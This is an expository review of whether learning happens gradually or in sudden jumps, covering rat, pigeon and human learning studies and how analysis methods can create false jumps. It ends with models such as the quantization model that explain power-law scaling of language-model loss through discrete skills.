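The most detailed case for gradual change comes from the 23 rats whose smooth group average appeared earlier as an example of what averaging can hide. When Harris examined each rat separately, most had also learned gradually. Each rat received 20 signals a day, each 30 seconds long. Harris counted how often a rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. One rat almost stopped responding after ten days, which left 22 for analysis.

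Based on fitted Weibull functions, the rats started responding, defined as reaching 10% of their final level, on trial 24 on average. All but one had started by the end of the second day. The rise from 10% to 90% then took an average of 129 trials, or more than six days. Harris checked whether this depended on how the responses were counted, because the rats also visited the tray less between signals as training went on.

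| How Harris counted responses | Average trial at 10% | Average trials from 10% to 90% | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole signal, minus the 30 seconds before it | 24 | 129 | 7 to 357 |
| Whole signal, minus the first day's average baseline | 36 | 97 | 4 to 355 |
| Last 5 seconds of the signal only | 23 | 116 | 21 to 475 |

The average rise is long in every row, but individual rats vary widely. One rat completed its rise in 7 trials on the first count, while the longest rise in the last row exceeds the experiment's 360 trials, so the fitted curve must have run beyond the data. A few very slow rats pull the averages up, so Rat 21, which Harris picked out as typical of many, gives a better impression of the ordinary case. It rose from 10% to 90% between trials 13 and 88. Rat 2, which was unusually late, rose between trials 113 and 222. Its rise took more trials than Rat 21's (109 against 75)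 but was shorter relative to the midpoint of its fitted curve (about 0.6 against 1.8).

Harris next tested whether a gradual process could explain the records as well as the more flexible Weibull function did. The gradual model was the standard exponential with a response threshold added, so that the rat does not respond until its association between signal and food exceeds a certain strength. Both functions have three parameters, but the exponential needs an extremely high threshold to combine a long delay with a steep rise, as the Weibull can. The Weibull should therefore have fitted better if the rats' responding rose abruptly, but the two functions fitted almost equally well. The Weibull accounted for 30.3% of the variance in the average rat's record and the exponential for 30.0%. These percentages are low because neither function can explain the trial-to-trial noise. Averaging over blocks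 of five trials raised them to 54.9% and 54.3%.

This is good evidence that a gradual process can explain these rats' records, but weaker evidence that they learned gradually, because Harris did not include a model with two or three jumps in the comparison. If a rat jumped to half its final rate on day 2 and to the full rate on day 8, a single smooth curve fitted to its record would rise slowly.

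### A jump that the analysis creates

A 2006 result from Morris and Bouton seemed to contradict the gradual account. They used the change-point algorithm to find the most abrupt change in each rat's record, lined the records up at that trial and averaged them. The average jumped immediately after the change point. Harris repeated the procedure with the 22 rats and found the same jump.

Harris then applied the same analysis to simulated rats. Each followed the smooth exponential fitted to one real rat, with random noise added on every trial, so none had a jump in its underlying learning. The aligned average still jumped, and by nearly the same amount. The algorithm tends to pick a point where an unusually low trial happens to precede an unusually high one. With noise as large as half the final response rate, the difference between two neighbouring trials has a standard deviation of about 0.7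 of that rate, so a long record will contain many large jumps by chance. Aligning the records at those jumps adds the chance differences together, which produces a jump in the average.

The simulation undermines aligned averages as evidence of sudden learning in noisy data, but it weakens the pigeon results less. A pigeon that has not pecked at a key for 40 trials produces almost no noise before the change, so chance is unlikely to misplace the start of responding. The individual Weibull fits also use no alignment. Harris notes that the rises in the rats were much longer than those in the 2004 survey, although the survey included rats visiting a food hopper, a very similar response. Species alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two sets of findings, and nobody has fully explained it.

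### Jumps between sessions

Animals usually train in daily sessions, and their performance can change overnight. Papachristos and Gallistel (2006), in *Autoshaped Head Poking in the Mouse*, applied the change-point algorithm to mice learning to poke their heads into a feeder before food arrived. In most mice, the upward changes were abrupt and tended to occur between sessions. Performance after learning was unstable, with large and lasting changes in both directions, much like the later drops in the pigeons.

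When an animal's performance jumps between sessions, the change takes no trials but may take many hours. Sleep can strengthen a memory, so part of the learning could happen gradually while nobody is testing the animal. A mouse may also perform better the next morning because it is rested or hungrier, without having learned more. In either case, the record includes performance only before and after the break, so we can't tell from it how performance changed in between. Comparing two distant checkpoints of a language model has a similar limitation.

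Deliano, Tabelow and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, show how a common way of plotting the data conceals such jumps. They reanalysed the records of 20 gerbils that had learned to cross a hurdle within five seconds of hearing a sound, to avoid a mild shock. Training took three sessions of 60 trials. Of three example animals, one made the transition during the first session, one during the second, and one at the break between those two sessions.

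Researchers usually plot such records with a moving window, so that the score for each trial is the share of correct responses among its neighbours. Suppose an animal gets everything wrong in the first session and everything right in the second. With a window of 51 trials, the plotted score starts to rise 25 trials before the break and does not reach 100% until about 25 trials after it. The animal appears to improve during a session in which it got nothing right. Deliano and colleagues fitted each session separately, which removes this error, and let the probability of success change within the window. They found changes both within sessions and between them. With separate fits, the estimates at the edge of a session rest on fewer trials and can differ across a break by chance, so Deliano and colleagues calculated a margin of error for every trial.

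### How gradual learning can produce a sudden response

Even a perfect record of a sudden response would not settle whether the animal learned suddenly. Psychologists since the 1940s have explained delayed responding by supposing that an association must reach a certain strength before it affects behaviour. Harris writes the idea as

R(t) = λ(1 − e^(−kt)) − θ, or zero if this is negative

The first term is the standard exponential growth of associative strength, at rate k, towards its maximum, λ. Strength grows from the first trial, but the animal does not respond until strength passes the threshold, θ.

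A threshold on its own explains less than it seems to. Let t₀ be the trial on which strength reaches the threshold. The formula can then be rewritten as

R(t) = (λ − θ)(1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

From t₀ onwards the response follows an ordinary exponential, and its rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/k trials whatever the threshold, so raising θ delays the response without making it steeper. The formula produces a late and abrupt response only if learning is very fast and the threshold is very close to the maximum. To match Rat 2's delay and rise, θ would have to be about 89% of λ, which is high but conceivable. To match a pigeon that ignored the key for 50 trials and then completed its rise in two, θ would have to be below λ by about a trillionth of a trillionth of λ.

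Abrupt responding is much easier to explain if the response has a ceiling as well as a threshold. Suppose that k is 0.02, that an animal starts to respond when the association reaches 60% of its maximum strength, and that it reaches its maximum response rate at 65%. The association takes about 110 trials to grow from 10% to 90%, but behaviour changes only during the seven or so trials between trials 46 and 53, as the association grows from 60% to 65%. If the threshold and ceiling were close enough together, behaviour would change within a single trial.

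Gallistel and colleagues accepted that associative strength might grow in this way. They objected that almost none of this growth would be visible in behaviour, and that a group's learning curve is no useful guide to how fast its members learn. They recommended measuring each animal's latency instead. In their preferred account, an animal decides once it has enough evidence, which also builds up gradually until it crosses a threshold. The accounts differ over what the animal accumulates and what should happen after the threshold. A decision should bring a response at full strength, while a growing association may bring a weak response that gets stronger.

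On that point, the rabbits' blinks and the rats' visits to the food tray favour growing strength, while the pigeons that changed within one trial fit a decision better. The width of the window may also depend on the response. A blink can be small or large, whereas a peck is closer to all-or-none, so the same kind of learning could look gradual in blinks and sudden in pecks. If the threshold belongs to the rat's response and not to the signal, the same θ should fit the records for two different signals. Harris tested this in a second experiment, in which each rat learned about two signals at once, one always followed by food and the other only a third of the time. Harris concluded that the results further supported the gradual rule.

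Spence's swap of the cues is still more direct, because it tests for the effects of learning before the animal shows any response to the correct cue.

### Fast knowledge and slow behaviour

Recent work in neuroscience has found that animals can gain knowledge quickly while their behaviour changes slowly, the reverse of the threshold account, in which knowledge grows slowly and behaviour jumps. The mice that told two tones apart sooner on trials without water showed this pattern, and Moore and Kuchibhotla report a nearly identical one in rats and ferrets across a wide range of tasks. They consider "slow or sudden" a false choice because one learning curve combines both processes.

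Moore and Kuchibhotla attribute the slow part of learning to experimenters keeping animals thirsty or hungry. A very thirsty mouse licks at everything early in a session, including the tone that brings no water, and a mouse that has drunk enough ignores both tones towards the end. Trained animals make such errors too, so the errors are weak evidence of what an animal knows. Moore and Kuchibhotla compare this to the study of infants. Babies do not usually reach for a hidden object until about eight months old, and Piaget inferred that younger ones did not know it still existed. But five-month-olds look longer when a hidden object turns out to have vanished, which suggests that they know hidden objects still exist but cannot yet show it by reaching.

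Testing animals without a reward can itself change their behaviour. Moore and Kuchibhotla cite a 1952 experiment in which trained rats ran faster after an expected reward failed to appear. Greater vigour alone, however, would be expected to increase licking to both tones and would not explain why the mice told them apart better. A more important limit is that even the fast process takes a few dozen trials, by Moore and Kuchibhotla's estimate. That is quick compared with the thousands of trials that some laboratory tasks require, but it is long enough for gradual growth, and Rat 21 needed only 75 trials for most of its rise.

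Harris and Gallistel, who had disagreed about the shape of individual learning curves, have since worked together on when responding starts. In *Information, certainty, and learning*, they trained 14 groups of rats with a light that preceded food. They varied the average time between food deliveries and the average time from the light to the food. The ratio of the first to the second, which they call informativeness, ranged from 1.5 to 300. A light that comes on ten seconds before food is highly informative if food arrives only every half hour, and much less so if food arrives every minute.

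The more informative the light, the fewer pairings the rats needed before they responded to it more than to the chamber in general. In earlier experiments with pigeons, doubling the ratio halved the number of pairings over most of the range, but in the rats it cut the number by only a little over a third. The rats' eventual rate of responding depended instead on how soon food followed the light, so the start of responding and its final level have different causes. Harris and Gallistel suggest that earlier studies of rodents disagreed about informativeness partly because their measures of when an animal had learned also depended on how much it ended up responding. A transition width measured from 10% to 90% of the final level has the same weakness. If two rats begin to respond on the same trial and increase their rates equally fast, the one with the higher final rate will take longer to reach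 it and will appear to have learned more gradually.

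## Sudden learning in people: word pairs, rules and practised skills

People can learn several separate things in one session, so an experimenter can record many examples of the same small kind of learning. In the classic task, a person studies a list of pairs, such as two letters and a number, and then tries to give the number when shown only the letters.

### Word pairs

Until the late 1950s, theories of verbal learning assumed that people's memory of a pair of items grew a little stronger each time they studied it. In 1957 Irvin Rock tried to test this in an experiment described in *The one-trial learning controversy and its aftermath* (Roediger and Arnold, 2012). One group studied the same list until they could recall all of it. For the other group, Rock replaced every pair that a person failed to recall with a new one from a large pool. If people had partly learned the pairs they failed,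 the second group should have needed more trials, because it kept losing that progress. Both groups needed the same number, and Rock concluded that people learn a pair all at once or not at all.

Critics objected that the replacements made the list easier, because the pairs a person fails are harder on average than the pairs in the pool. Suppose that half of the pool is easy, with a 60% chance of being learned on any trial, and half is hard, with a 20% chance. Someone who starts with five of each will learn about three easy pairs and one hard one on the first trial, leaving two easy and four hard. On the next trial, the person can expect to learn 2.0 of those six pairs, compared with 2.4 of six fresh pairs from the pool. So if learning were all-or-none and pairs differed in difficulty, the group with replacements should have finished first. The tie could mean that the other group's partial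 learning made up for its harder list, which is the opposite of Rock's conclusion.

In 1960, Estes reached the same conclusion as Rock, starting from a theory that had originally implied gradual learning. The theory treats a stimulus as many small elements. A person notices only some of them on each trial and connects those to the response, so the chance of a correct answer rises gradually. If the stimulus has only one element, the theory implies that this chance rises in a single jump.

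Bower (1961), in *Application of a Model to Paired-Associate Learning*, turned the one-element version into numerical predictions. Twenty-nine students each learned ten pairs of consonants, half of them going with the number 1 and half with 2. In Bower's model, a student who has not learned a pair guesses, and is right half the time. On every trial the student has the same chance, c, of learning the pair for good. The probability of an error on trial n is therefore

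½ × (1 − c)^(n−1)

The students made 1.45 errors per pair on average, which gives c = 0.34. But a gradual model that cuts the probability of an error by 34% on each trial gives the same average curve.

Bower distinguished the two models by the order of the errors. Under the gradual model, an error happens by chance and has no bearing on whether the student will get the pair right next time. Under the all-or-none model, an error means the student has not learned the pair yet, so errors should come in clumps and then stop.

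| Per pair | All-or-none model | Students | Gradual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of the last error | 2.18 | 2.33 | 3.08 |
| Changes between right and wrong | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.83 |
| Errors standing alone | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Chance that a correct answer follows an error | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The all-or-none model came closer than the gradual model on 17 of the 19 statistics for which Bower had predictions from both. In a larger set of 760 records, Bower counted how many more errors followed an error on a given trial. The number stayed about the same from trial 1 to trial 6, as if each error put the student back at the beginning. If learning were gradual, the number should have fallen steadily.

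This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because Bower's gradual model gave every student and every pair the same learning rate. Suppose half of the pairs lose 60% of their error probability on each trial and half lose 20%. An error on a late trial will then nearly always involve a slow pair, which has more errors still to come than a fast one. The expected number of later errors falls only from 1.17 after an error on trial 1 to 1.03 after one on trial 3, even though every pair is learned gradually. After an error on trial 6 it is 0.64, so these two rates alone would not give Bower's flat line, though a wider spread of rates would come closer.

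*A Fundamental Property of All-or-None Models* (Suppes and Ginsberg, 1963) proposed a test that is less affected by such differences. If an error proves that a person has not yet learned a pair, then every trial before the last error belongs to the unlearned period, and accuracy over those trials should be flat. The speed of learning doesn't matter, because it affects only how long the flat period lasts. In Bower's data, overall accuracy had reached 96% by trial 7, but accuracy before the last error stayed close to 50%. Suppes and Ginsberg ran 16 tests of this kind on seven experiments with children, adults and rats, and none showed a significant rise.

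They were not fully satisfied with the result. Accuracy before the last error tended to rise slightly, though never significantly in any one test. Quick learners also drop out of such an average early, leaving the later trials to people who may be doing worse, which can hide a rise in each person's record. When Suppes and Ginsberg divided each learner's trials before the last error into equal fractions, so that quick and slow learners counted at every point, some of the curves rose significantly. A flat stretch can also be well above chance. In one experiment, 48 first-grade children pressed one of two buttons to say whether two sets were identical. Before their last error they were right 80% of the time, so whatever they learned in the final step was only part of the skill.

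The dispute dominated research on verbal learning for about eight years and then faded unresolved. Roediger and Arnold think the field dismissed Rock and Estes too quickly, and that how people form associations is still an open question. The evidence from word pairs fits a single jump well for the simplest material, where the person already knows the possible answers and only has to connect them to the prompts. Bower chose his material for that reason and left the learning of unfamiliar responses for later work.

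### Rules

A sudden jump in learning is easier to imagine when there is a rule to discover. In a typical experiment, people learn by trial and error to sort figures into two categories. The figures vary in colour, shape, size and position, but only one of these dimensions matters. Bower and Tom Trabasso supposed that people try one dimension after another and solve the problem on the trial when they start attending to the right one. In *Component Learning in the Four-Category Concept Problem*, Trabasso and Bower (1964) report that accuracy before the solution was flat at 50% in all their earlier studies.

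The 1964 experiment combined two such rules. Its four categories were orange circles, orange triangles, blue circles and blue triangles, so a student had to find out that both colour and shape mattered. Two other groups of 40 students got one half of the answer in advance and had to find only the other half. If the halves are independent, the chance of a correct answer on the full problem should be the product of the chances on the two halves. This calculation predicted 18.4 errors per student, and the students made 18.7. Someone who had solved one half would be right about 50% of the time, so an individual record should have three levels (25%, 50% and 100%), but the average curve rose smoothly from 30% to 100% over 85 trials.

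The multiplication shows that even a task with only two parts can have an average curve with no visible plateau. Trabasso and Bower point out that it would work equally well if both halves were learned gradually, so it is not evidence that either was learned in a jump.

Two years later, Trabasso and Bower (1966), in *Presolution Dimensional Shifts in Concept Identification*, found that people were learning during the flat period. While they were still getting half the answers wrong, the experimenters repeatedly switched which of two dimensions was relevant. The switches slowed people down, much as swapping the cues had slowed Spence's rats. If people had picked each new guess at random and remembered nothing of earlier ones, the switches should have made no difference. The proposed explanation was that people rule out a dimension after it leads them to a wrong answer, and so ignore it for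 a while after it becomes relevant. This progress by elimination did not appear in their scores.

All-or-none models do not fit every task of this type. *Concept formation by kindergarten children in a card sorting task* reports that such a model was inadequate for the children, even though they gave few correct solutions before mastering the task.

### The backward learning curve

Hayes suggested in 1953 that researchers line up people's records at the point where each person reaches a set criterion, then average backwards and forwards from there, so that averaging doesn't hide a jump. Psychologists call the result a backward learning curve. Smith and Ell (2015) revived the method in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* for two experiments in which people sorted patterns by a simple rule. The researchers scored answers in blocks of six trials and set the criterion at five correct out of six,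 sustained over many blocks.

In the first experiment, people's average accuracy was 0.56 before the criterion and 0.97 after it. In the second, it was 0.55 before and 0.96 after. Almost all of this change came between the block just before the criterion and the block that met it, when accuracy rose by 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

Lining up records in this way can create a false jump, as it did with Harris's simulated rats. The person must have failed the block just before the criterion, or the run would have started earlier, and must have passed the next one. Someone who is right 90% of the time throughout will fail about one block in nine by getting four or fewer out of six. The average score is 64% in those blocks and 93% in the others, so the backward curve rises from 64% to 93% at the criterion even though the person hasn't improved. Two blocks before the criterion,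 where there is hardly any selection, the average is about 90%. The artefact therefore appears as a dip just before the criterion, whereas a real jump follows a long stretch of low scores.

Smith and Ell measured the artefact with 676 simulated learners, pairing each of 26 true accuracies before the criterion (0.50 to 0.75) with each of 26 after it (0.75 to 1.00). They ran each combination 10,000 times and looked up which true accuracies produced scores like the human ones. A score of 0.55 before the criterion corresponded to a true accuracy of about 0.56, and a score of 0.96 after it corresponded to about 0.96. The selection made almost no difference because people who are nearly guessing rarely get five out of six right.

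These figures are averages over many blocks, and selection has a stronger effect on the single block next to the criterion. If true accuracy were 0.55, that block would average about 0.49. All the simulated learners switched in one step, so the simulation tests the size of the change better than its speed. But an average of 0.55 over the earlier blocks makes a long climb unlikely, and the jump in these experiments is hard to dismiss as an artifact.

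### Do leaps rule out gradient descent?

Smith and Ell went further and concluded from the leap that "humans descend no gradient in rule-based tasks." Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error.

Smith and Ell tested two well-known models of how people learn categories. ALCOVE compares each new pattern with remembered examples, and the part of COVIS that they used picks a dimension and adjusts a cut-off along it. Both learn by small adjustments, yet both appeared to leap at the criterion under thousands of combinations of settings. Smith and Ell then switched off each model's learning just before the criterion and tested it for another 100 blocks. Its true accuracy was already high. With the settings that best matched the human data, ALCOVE was above 90% one block before the criterion,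 so its leap was the artefact described above. A saved checkpoint of a language model can be tested in the same way, but a person can't, because no experimenter can switch off a person's learning.

The simulations are good evidence against these two models, at least with settings that psychologists normally use. They are much weaker evidence against gradient descent in general, because small changes in weights need not produce small changes in performance. The simplest example is a network with two weights in a row, whose output p is the product of the two and should be 1. If the weights start out equal and positive, and gradient descent moves in very small steps, then with time measured in suitable units

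dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. While both weights are close to zero, changing either one barely reduces the error, because each has its effect only through the other. So p hardly moves for a long time and then rises quickly. A smaller starting value lengthens the wait but doesn't slow the rise. If p starts at one millionth, it reaches one half at time 6.9, and its rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units of time. If it starts at one trillionth, it reaches one half at time 13.8, and the rise still takes 2.2 units.

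Larger networks also behave like this. Developers train transformers, the networks behind language models, in small steps by gradient descent, yet the loss of one transformer fell abruptly when it acquired syntax. A sudden jump in a person's score is therefore compatible with small underlying adjustments. Smith and Ell acknowledge that newer models related to ALCOVE might do better.

Another of their findings supports deliberate rule-finding more directly. In the experiment with the 0.38 rise, people learned the rule easily even when their only feedback was a summary at the end of each block. It is hard to adjust the response to each pattern from a summary, but people can easily use one to check a rule they have in mind.

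### Practised skills

People can take months to become faster or more accurate at a skill, and averaging their progress gives the smooth curves on which the power law of practice is based. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, had enough data to examine individual curves. They analysed 25,280 records from Lumosity, an online programme of cognitive exercises. Each record held one person's first 500 scores on one of four tasks, such as judging whether a symbol matches the previous one or listing words that begin with three given letters.

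A single power law accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the average curve for every task. Donner and Hardy also fitted the individual records with several power laws joined end to end, and two or three pieces usually fitted best. According to an article for the Psychonomic Society, one smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of the participants, depending on the task.

Counting pieces is difficult because a curve with more pieces always fits at least as well, even if the extra pieces fit only noise. Researchers therefore use a formula that penalises each extra piece. Donner and Hardy tested several such formulas on 4,000 simulated curves for which they knew the true number of pieces.

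| Method | Found a break where there was none | Missed the breaks in a broken curve |
|---|---|---|
| AICc, a lenient penalty | 48% | 6% |
| BIC, a severe penalty | 0% | 48% |
| AICc with an extra check (their choice) | 18% | 22% |

The method they chose found breaks in roughly four-fifths of the real records, too many for false alarms at this rate to explain. But it got the exact number of pieces wrong in more than half of the simulated curves, so the number of breaks in any one person's record is uncertain.

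The simulations also assumed that the noise in each score was independent of the noise in the previous one. Donner and Hardy estimated the size of the noise from sets of three consecutive scores, by comparing the middle score with the two on either side. A bad week lowers all three scores together, so it barely affects the estimate. The method would then treat the bad week as part of the learning curve, and might put a break at its start and another at its end. The choice of smooth curve could also produce some breaks. A single power law cannot start slowly and then speed up, as the delayed exponential of Evans and colleagues can, so fitting a person who learned that way might take two pieces.

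The breaks that Donner and Hardy found were also quite unlike the leaps in rule learning. In 78% of cases performance dropped before recovering, and in over 80% of cases the new curve overtook the old one within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy suggest that people switch to a better strategy that they cannot yet carry out well. They argue that neither forgetting nor several people sharing an account would explain the later gains. Between breaks, improvement was smooth. After allowing for noise, one power law per person explained 86% of the variation and the joined curves explained 91%, so a smooth curve without breaks already described most of the learning.

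A smaller study by Adi-Japha, Karni and colleagues, *A Shift in Task Routines During the Learning of a Motor Skill*, found a similar change within one session. In it, 17 students typed the same five-key sequence 150 times. Their speed varied too much for the change-point methods that worked on pigeons, so the researchers tracked the variability itself. In 14 students, typing times first became consistent, then erratic without any change in average speed, and then consistent again. In this last phase the students were faster than their early progress predicted. The group average also had three such phases, but for 13 of the 17 students it was misleading about when the phases occurred, or whether they occurred at all.

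The case for sudden learning is strongest for simple rules, where people go from near chance to near perfect within a few trials and the known artefact is too small to explain the jump. People probably learn simple word pairs suddenly too, but each pair yields only a handful of right and wrong answers, too few to rule out a fast gradual process with varying rates. Practised skills seem different, because people improve at them gradually over weeks or months, with occasional changes of direction that often make them worse before they get better.

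## How discrete skills can add up to a power-law loss

A language model's average loss falls roughly as a power law as it learns an unknown number of facts, spellings and rules over a long period of training. In 2023 Eric Michaud and three colleagues at MIT proposed, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, that this power law could be an average over a very large number of skills, each acquired all-or-none. They called these skills quanta, after Planck's packets of energy.

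### From frequencies to loss

The quantization model assumes that predicting text breaks down into a list of skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some skills help with more tokens than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The model also assumes that the frequencies follow a power law, so that a random token needs the k-th skill with probability

p_k = k^(−(a+1)) / ζ(a+1)

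Here a is a positive constant, and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^(−(a+1)) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, Δ. Once a network has the first n skills, the loss it could still remove is

R(n) = Δ × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ [Δ/ζ(a+1)] × ∫ₙ^∞ k^(−(a+1)) dk = Δ n^(−a) / [a ζ(a+1)]

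If the frequencies fall as k^(−(a+1)), the remaining loss falls roughly as n^(−a). Michaud and colleagues also let Δ vary from skill to skill, and under a range of assumptions the result was still a power law or close to one.

With a = 1 the numbers are easy to check, because ζ(2) is π²/6, or about 1.645.

| Skills learned | Reducible loss remaining | Removed by the next skill, as a share of the original total | Removed by the next skill, as a share of what remains |
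|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| 1 | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 1% |

If the reducible loss started at 3, learning the 101st skill would lower it by less than 0.0002, which is too little to see on a graph of the whole curve, even though the network would go from failing on every token that needs the skill to succeeding on all of them.

Language models have much smaller exponents. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of six models from the open Pythia family, which fell with model size as a power law with exponent 0.083. With a = 0.083, the first skill accounts for only 8% of the total and the 101st for about 0.05%. Individual skills are still invisible in the loss curve, and halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

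A skill's place in the list depends only on how much it helps with prediction. A skill that people care about a lot, but that is rarely needed to predict text, can come very late and barely change the average loss.

### From skills to parameters, data and steps

Nobody can directly count n, the number of skills a network has, so further assumptions are needed to relate it to the quantities loss is usually plotted against. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the total number of parameters, N, and the loss falls as N^(−a).

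For data, the model assumes that a network needs a minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. A training set of D examples contains about D × p_k examples of skill k, and the last skill learned is the one for which D × p_k = τ. So n is proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). The same exponent applies to training steps if the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

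With a = 1, halving the remaining loss takes twice as many parameters but four times as much data or training. The model learns the hundredth skill after 10,000 times as many training steps as the first, and the 101st after 10,201 times as many. At that point, training for 2% more steps adds one skill and lowers the remaining loss by 1%. On logarithmic axes, the curve of loss against training steps is a staircase with very small drops and an overall slope of −1/2.

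### Multitask sparse parity

To test whether a real network could behave like this, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem out of 500 subtasks. Each input is a string of 600 ones and zeros. The first 500 digits contain a single 1, whose position identifies the subtask. Each subtask uses its own set of three digits from the remaining 100, and the network must determine whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even.

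The subtasks are equally hard, but some appear more often than others. With a = 0.4, the most common one makes up about 35% of the examples, and the rarest makes up about one in 17,000. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units and trained for 200,000 steps, with 20,000 examples per step.

The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law. The same pattern appeared across different parameter counts and training set sizes, although the results for parameters were noisier. Chance differences in the starting weights may have affected which subtasks a small network learned.

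The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a power-law loss in a trained network. It is much weaker evidence about language, because the researchers built the power-law frequencies into the data and chose subtasks in which partial learning barely helps. Few things a language model learns are like this. In these subtasks, a network that has learned two of the three relevant positions still does no better than chance, since the third digit is equally likely to make the total odd or even.

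### Why rarer skills arrive later

The quantization model simply assumes that a skill's learning time is inversely proportional to its frequency. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive this from gradient descent. Their model represents each skill by the product of two weights, just like the two-weight network whose output hardly moved for a long time and then rose quickly. If s₀ is a skill's starting level and 1 means fully learned, then in suitable units of time

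s_k(T) = 1 / [1 + (1/s₀ − 1) e^(−2 p_k T)]

Each skill follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched in time by 1/p_k, so rare skills take longer both to start and to rise. If every skill starts at one millionth, the relative width is 0.32 for all of them. On a logarithmic time axis, their curves would differ only in position.

Several skills can be learned at once, even in this model. With a = 1 and the same starting level, the first few skills are well separated. But the seventh passes 10% before the sixth reaches 90%, and after that the skills overlap more and more. The loss still follows the predicted power law.

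Nam and colleagues tested the formula on a network learning five parity subtasks. A network trained on just one subtask learned about 22 times more slowly than the formula predicted, presumably because a real network must first learn which digits matter. After correcting for this one constant, they could predict when each of the five skills would emerge. Emergence times in a transformer also grew with rank as k^(a+1).

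The real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill. It spread each skill over several hidden units, some slower than others, so even the curve for a single subtask was a sum of several S-shaped curves. What counts as one discrete skill therefore depends on how closely one looks. As the training set grew, by contrast, the real network improved more abruptly than predicted. The formula for data assumes that a network partly learns a skill even when it has seen fewer examples than it needs, which was about 800 per skill in this case.

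### Skills that compete

Both models assume that learning one skill has no effect on the others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) shows that this assumption can fail even for two unrelated parity tasks. One task was ten times as common as the other, so the rarer one should have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and it began to improve rapidly just as the more common one was finishing, which the paper calls the domino effect.

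A "geometry model" explains this by representing each skill as a direction in the space of the network's weights. A skill's level is the distance the weights have moved in its direction. Under plain gradient descent, skills at right angles to each other don't interfere, and the rarer skill takes longer in proportion to its rarity. But developers usually train networks with Adam, a method that rescales the update to each weight. In an extreme version of Adam, every weight moves by the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether it moves up or down. The more common skill has the larger gradient, which determines the direction for nearly every weight, so the rarer skill is delayed until the network has learned the more common one. The more common skill's gradient then vanishes, and the network learns the rarer skill at full speed.

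Liu and colleagues summarise this competition in a formula for u_k, the part of skill k that is still missing:

du_k/dt = −η p_k u_k / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

Here η is a learning rate and N₀ represents updates that help no skill. If N₀ is zero and each skill is far more common than the next, the network learns the skills one after another, and each takes the same time. In this "domino model", the network learns the k-th skill at a time proportional to k instead of k^(a+1), so the loss falls with training steps as S^(−a), faster than the quantization model predicts.

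Published scaling laws do not clearly favour either prediction. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given that parameter exponent, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the domino model predicts 0.34. A later refit of Chinchilla's results put the data exponent at 0.37. In multitask sparse parity, Liu and colleagues found that the Adam settings that trained best tended to give exponents between the two predictions.

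Competition also makes it harder to infer the frequencies from the loss. When the geometry model has more skills than weights, the directions overlap, and progress on one skill can help or harm another. With frequencies proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to a = 0, the quantization model predicts no power-law improvement with size, but the geometry model gave an exponent of about 0.34. Frequency alone also doesn't determine the order of learning, because a network may have to learn one skill before it can learn another that depends on it.

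### When data runs out

Researchers have recently used the quantization model to predict the loss of language models that read the same text several times because new text is scarce. Chinchilla's formula adds one term for model size and another for data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β

where U is the number of different tokens in the training set and E is the floor. Because the terms are separate, the benefit of extra data should be the same for a small model as for a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million different tokens. The benefit of extra data grew with model size.

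Discrete skills offer a natural explanation. A small model runs out of room for new skills before it runs out of examples, so more text does little for it. Michaud turned this idea into a formula in 2026:

L = E + n^(−a), with 1/n = A/N + B/U^(1/(a+1))

If the parameters and the data would each allow 100 skills on their own, this gives n = 50. A strict reading of the quantization model would give 100, since the network has enough of both to learn that many. Xu and colleagues therefore added a constant that controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other, and called the result SoftQ.

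| Formula | Fitted constants | Typical error, all 20 results | Typical error, predicting the 400-million-token results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Quantization | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

SoftQ also gave the best fit to another group's data. Xu and colleagues then used it to estimate the benefit of a training method that randomly hides some input tokens. With 200 to 400 million tokens, the method had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much text.

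These fits are good evidence that model size and data jointly limit learning, but not that skills are discrete. The formulas depend on how many skills a network has learned, not on how suddenly it learned them. A theory in which size and data jointly limited gradual progress could use the same equations.

### Power laws from gradual learning

Several theories derive power laws without assuming discrete skills. Sharma and Kaplan assume that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold. A network with N parameters can divide this surface into roughly N cells, each with a width proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network approximates a smooth function by a flat piece in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width, so its squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions. In this account, adding parameters makes the approximation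 finer everywhere, and no ability appears abruptly.

Other theories, including one by Bordelon and colleagues, divide the error into many components, which a network learns at different rates. These theories closely resemble the quantization model, except that each component can improve gradually.

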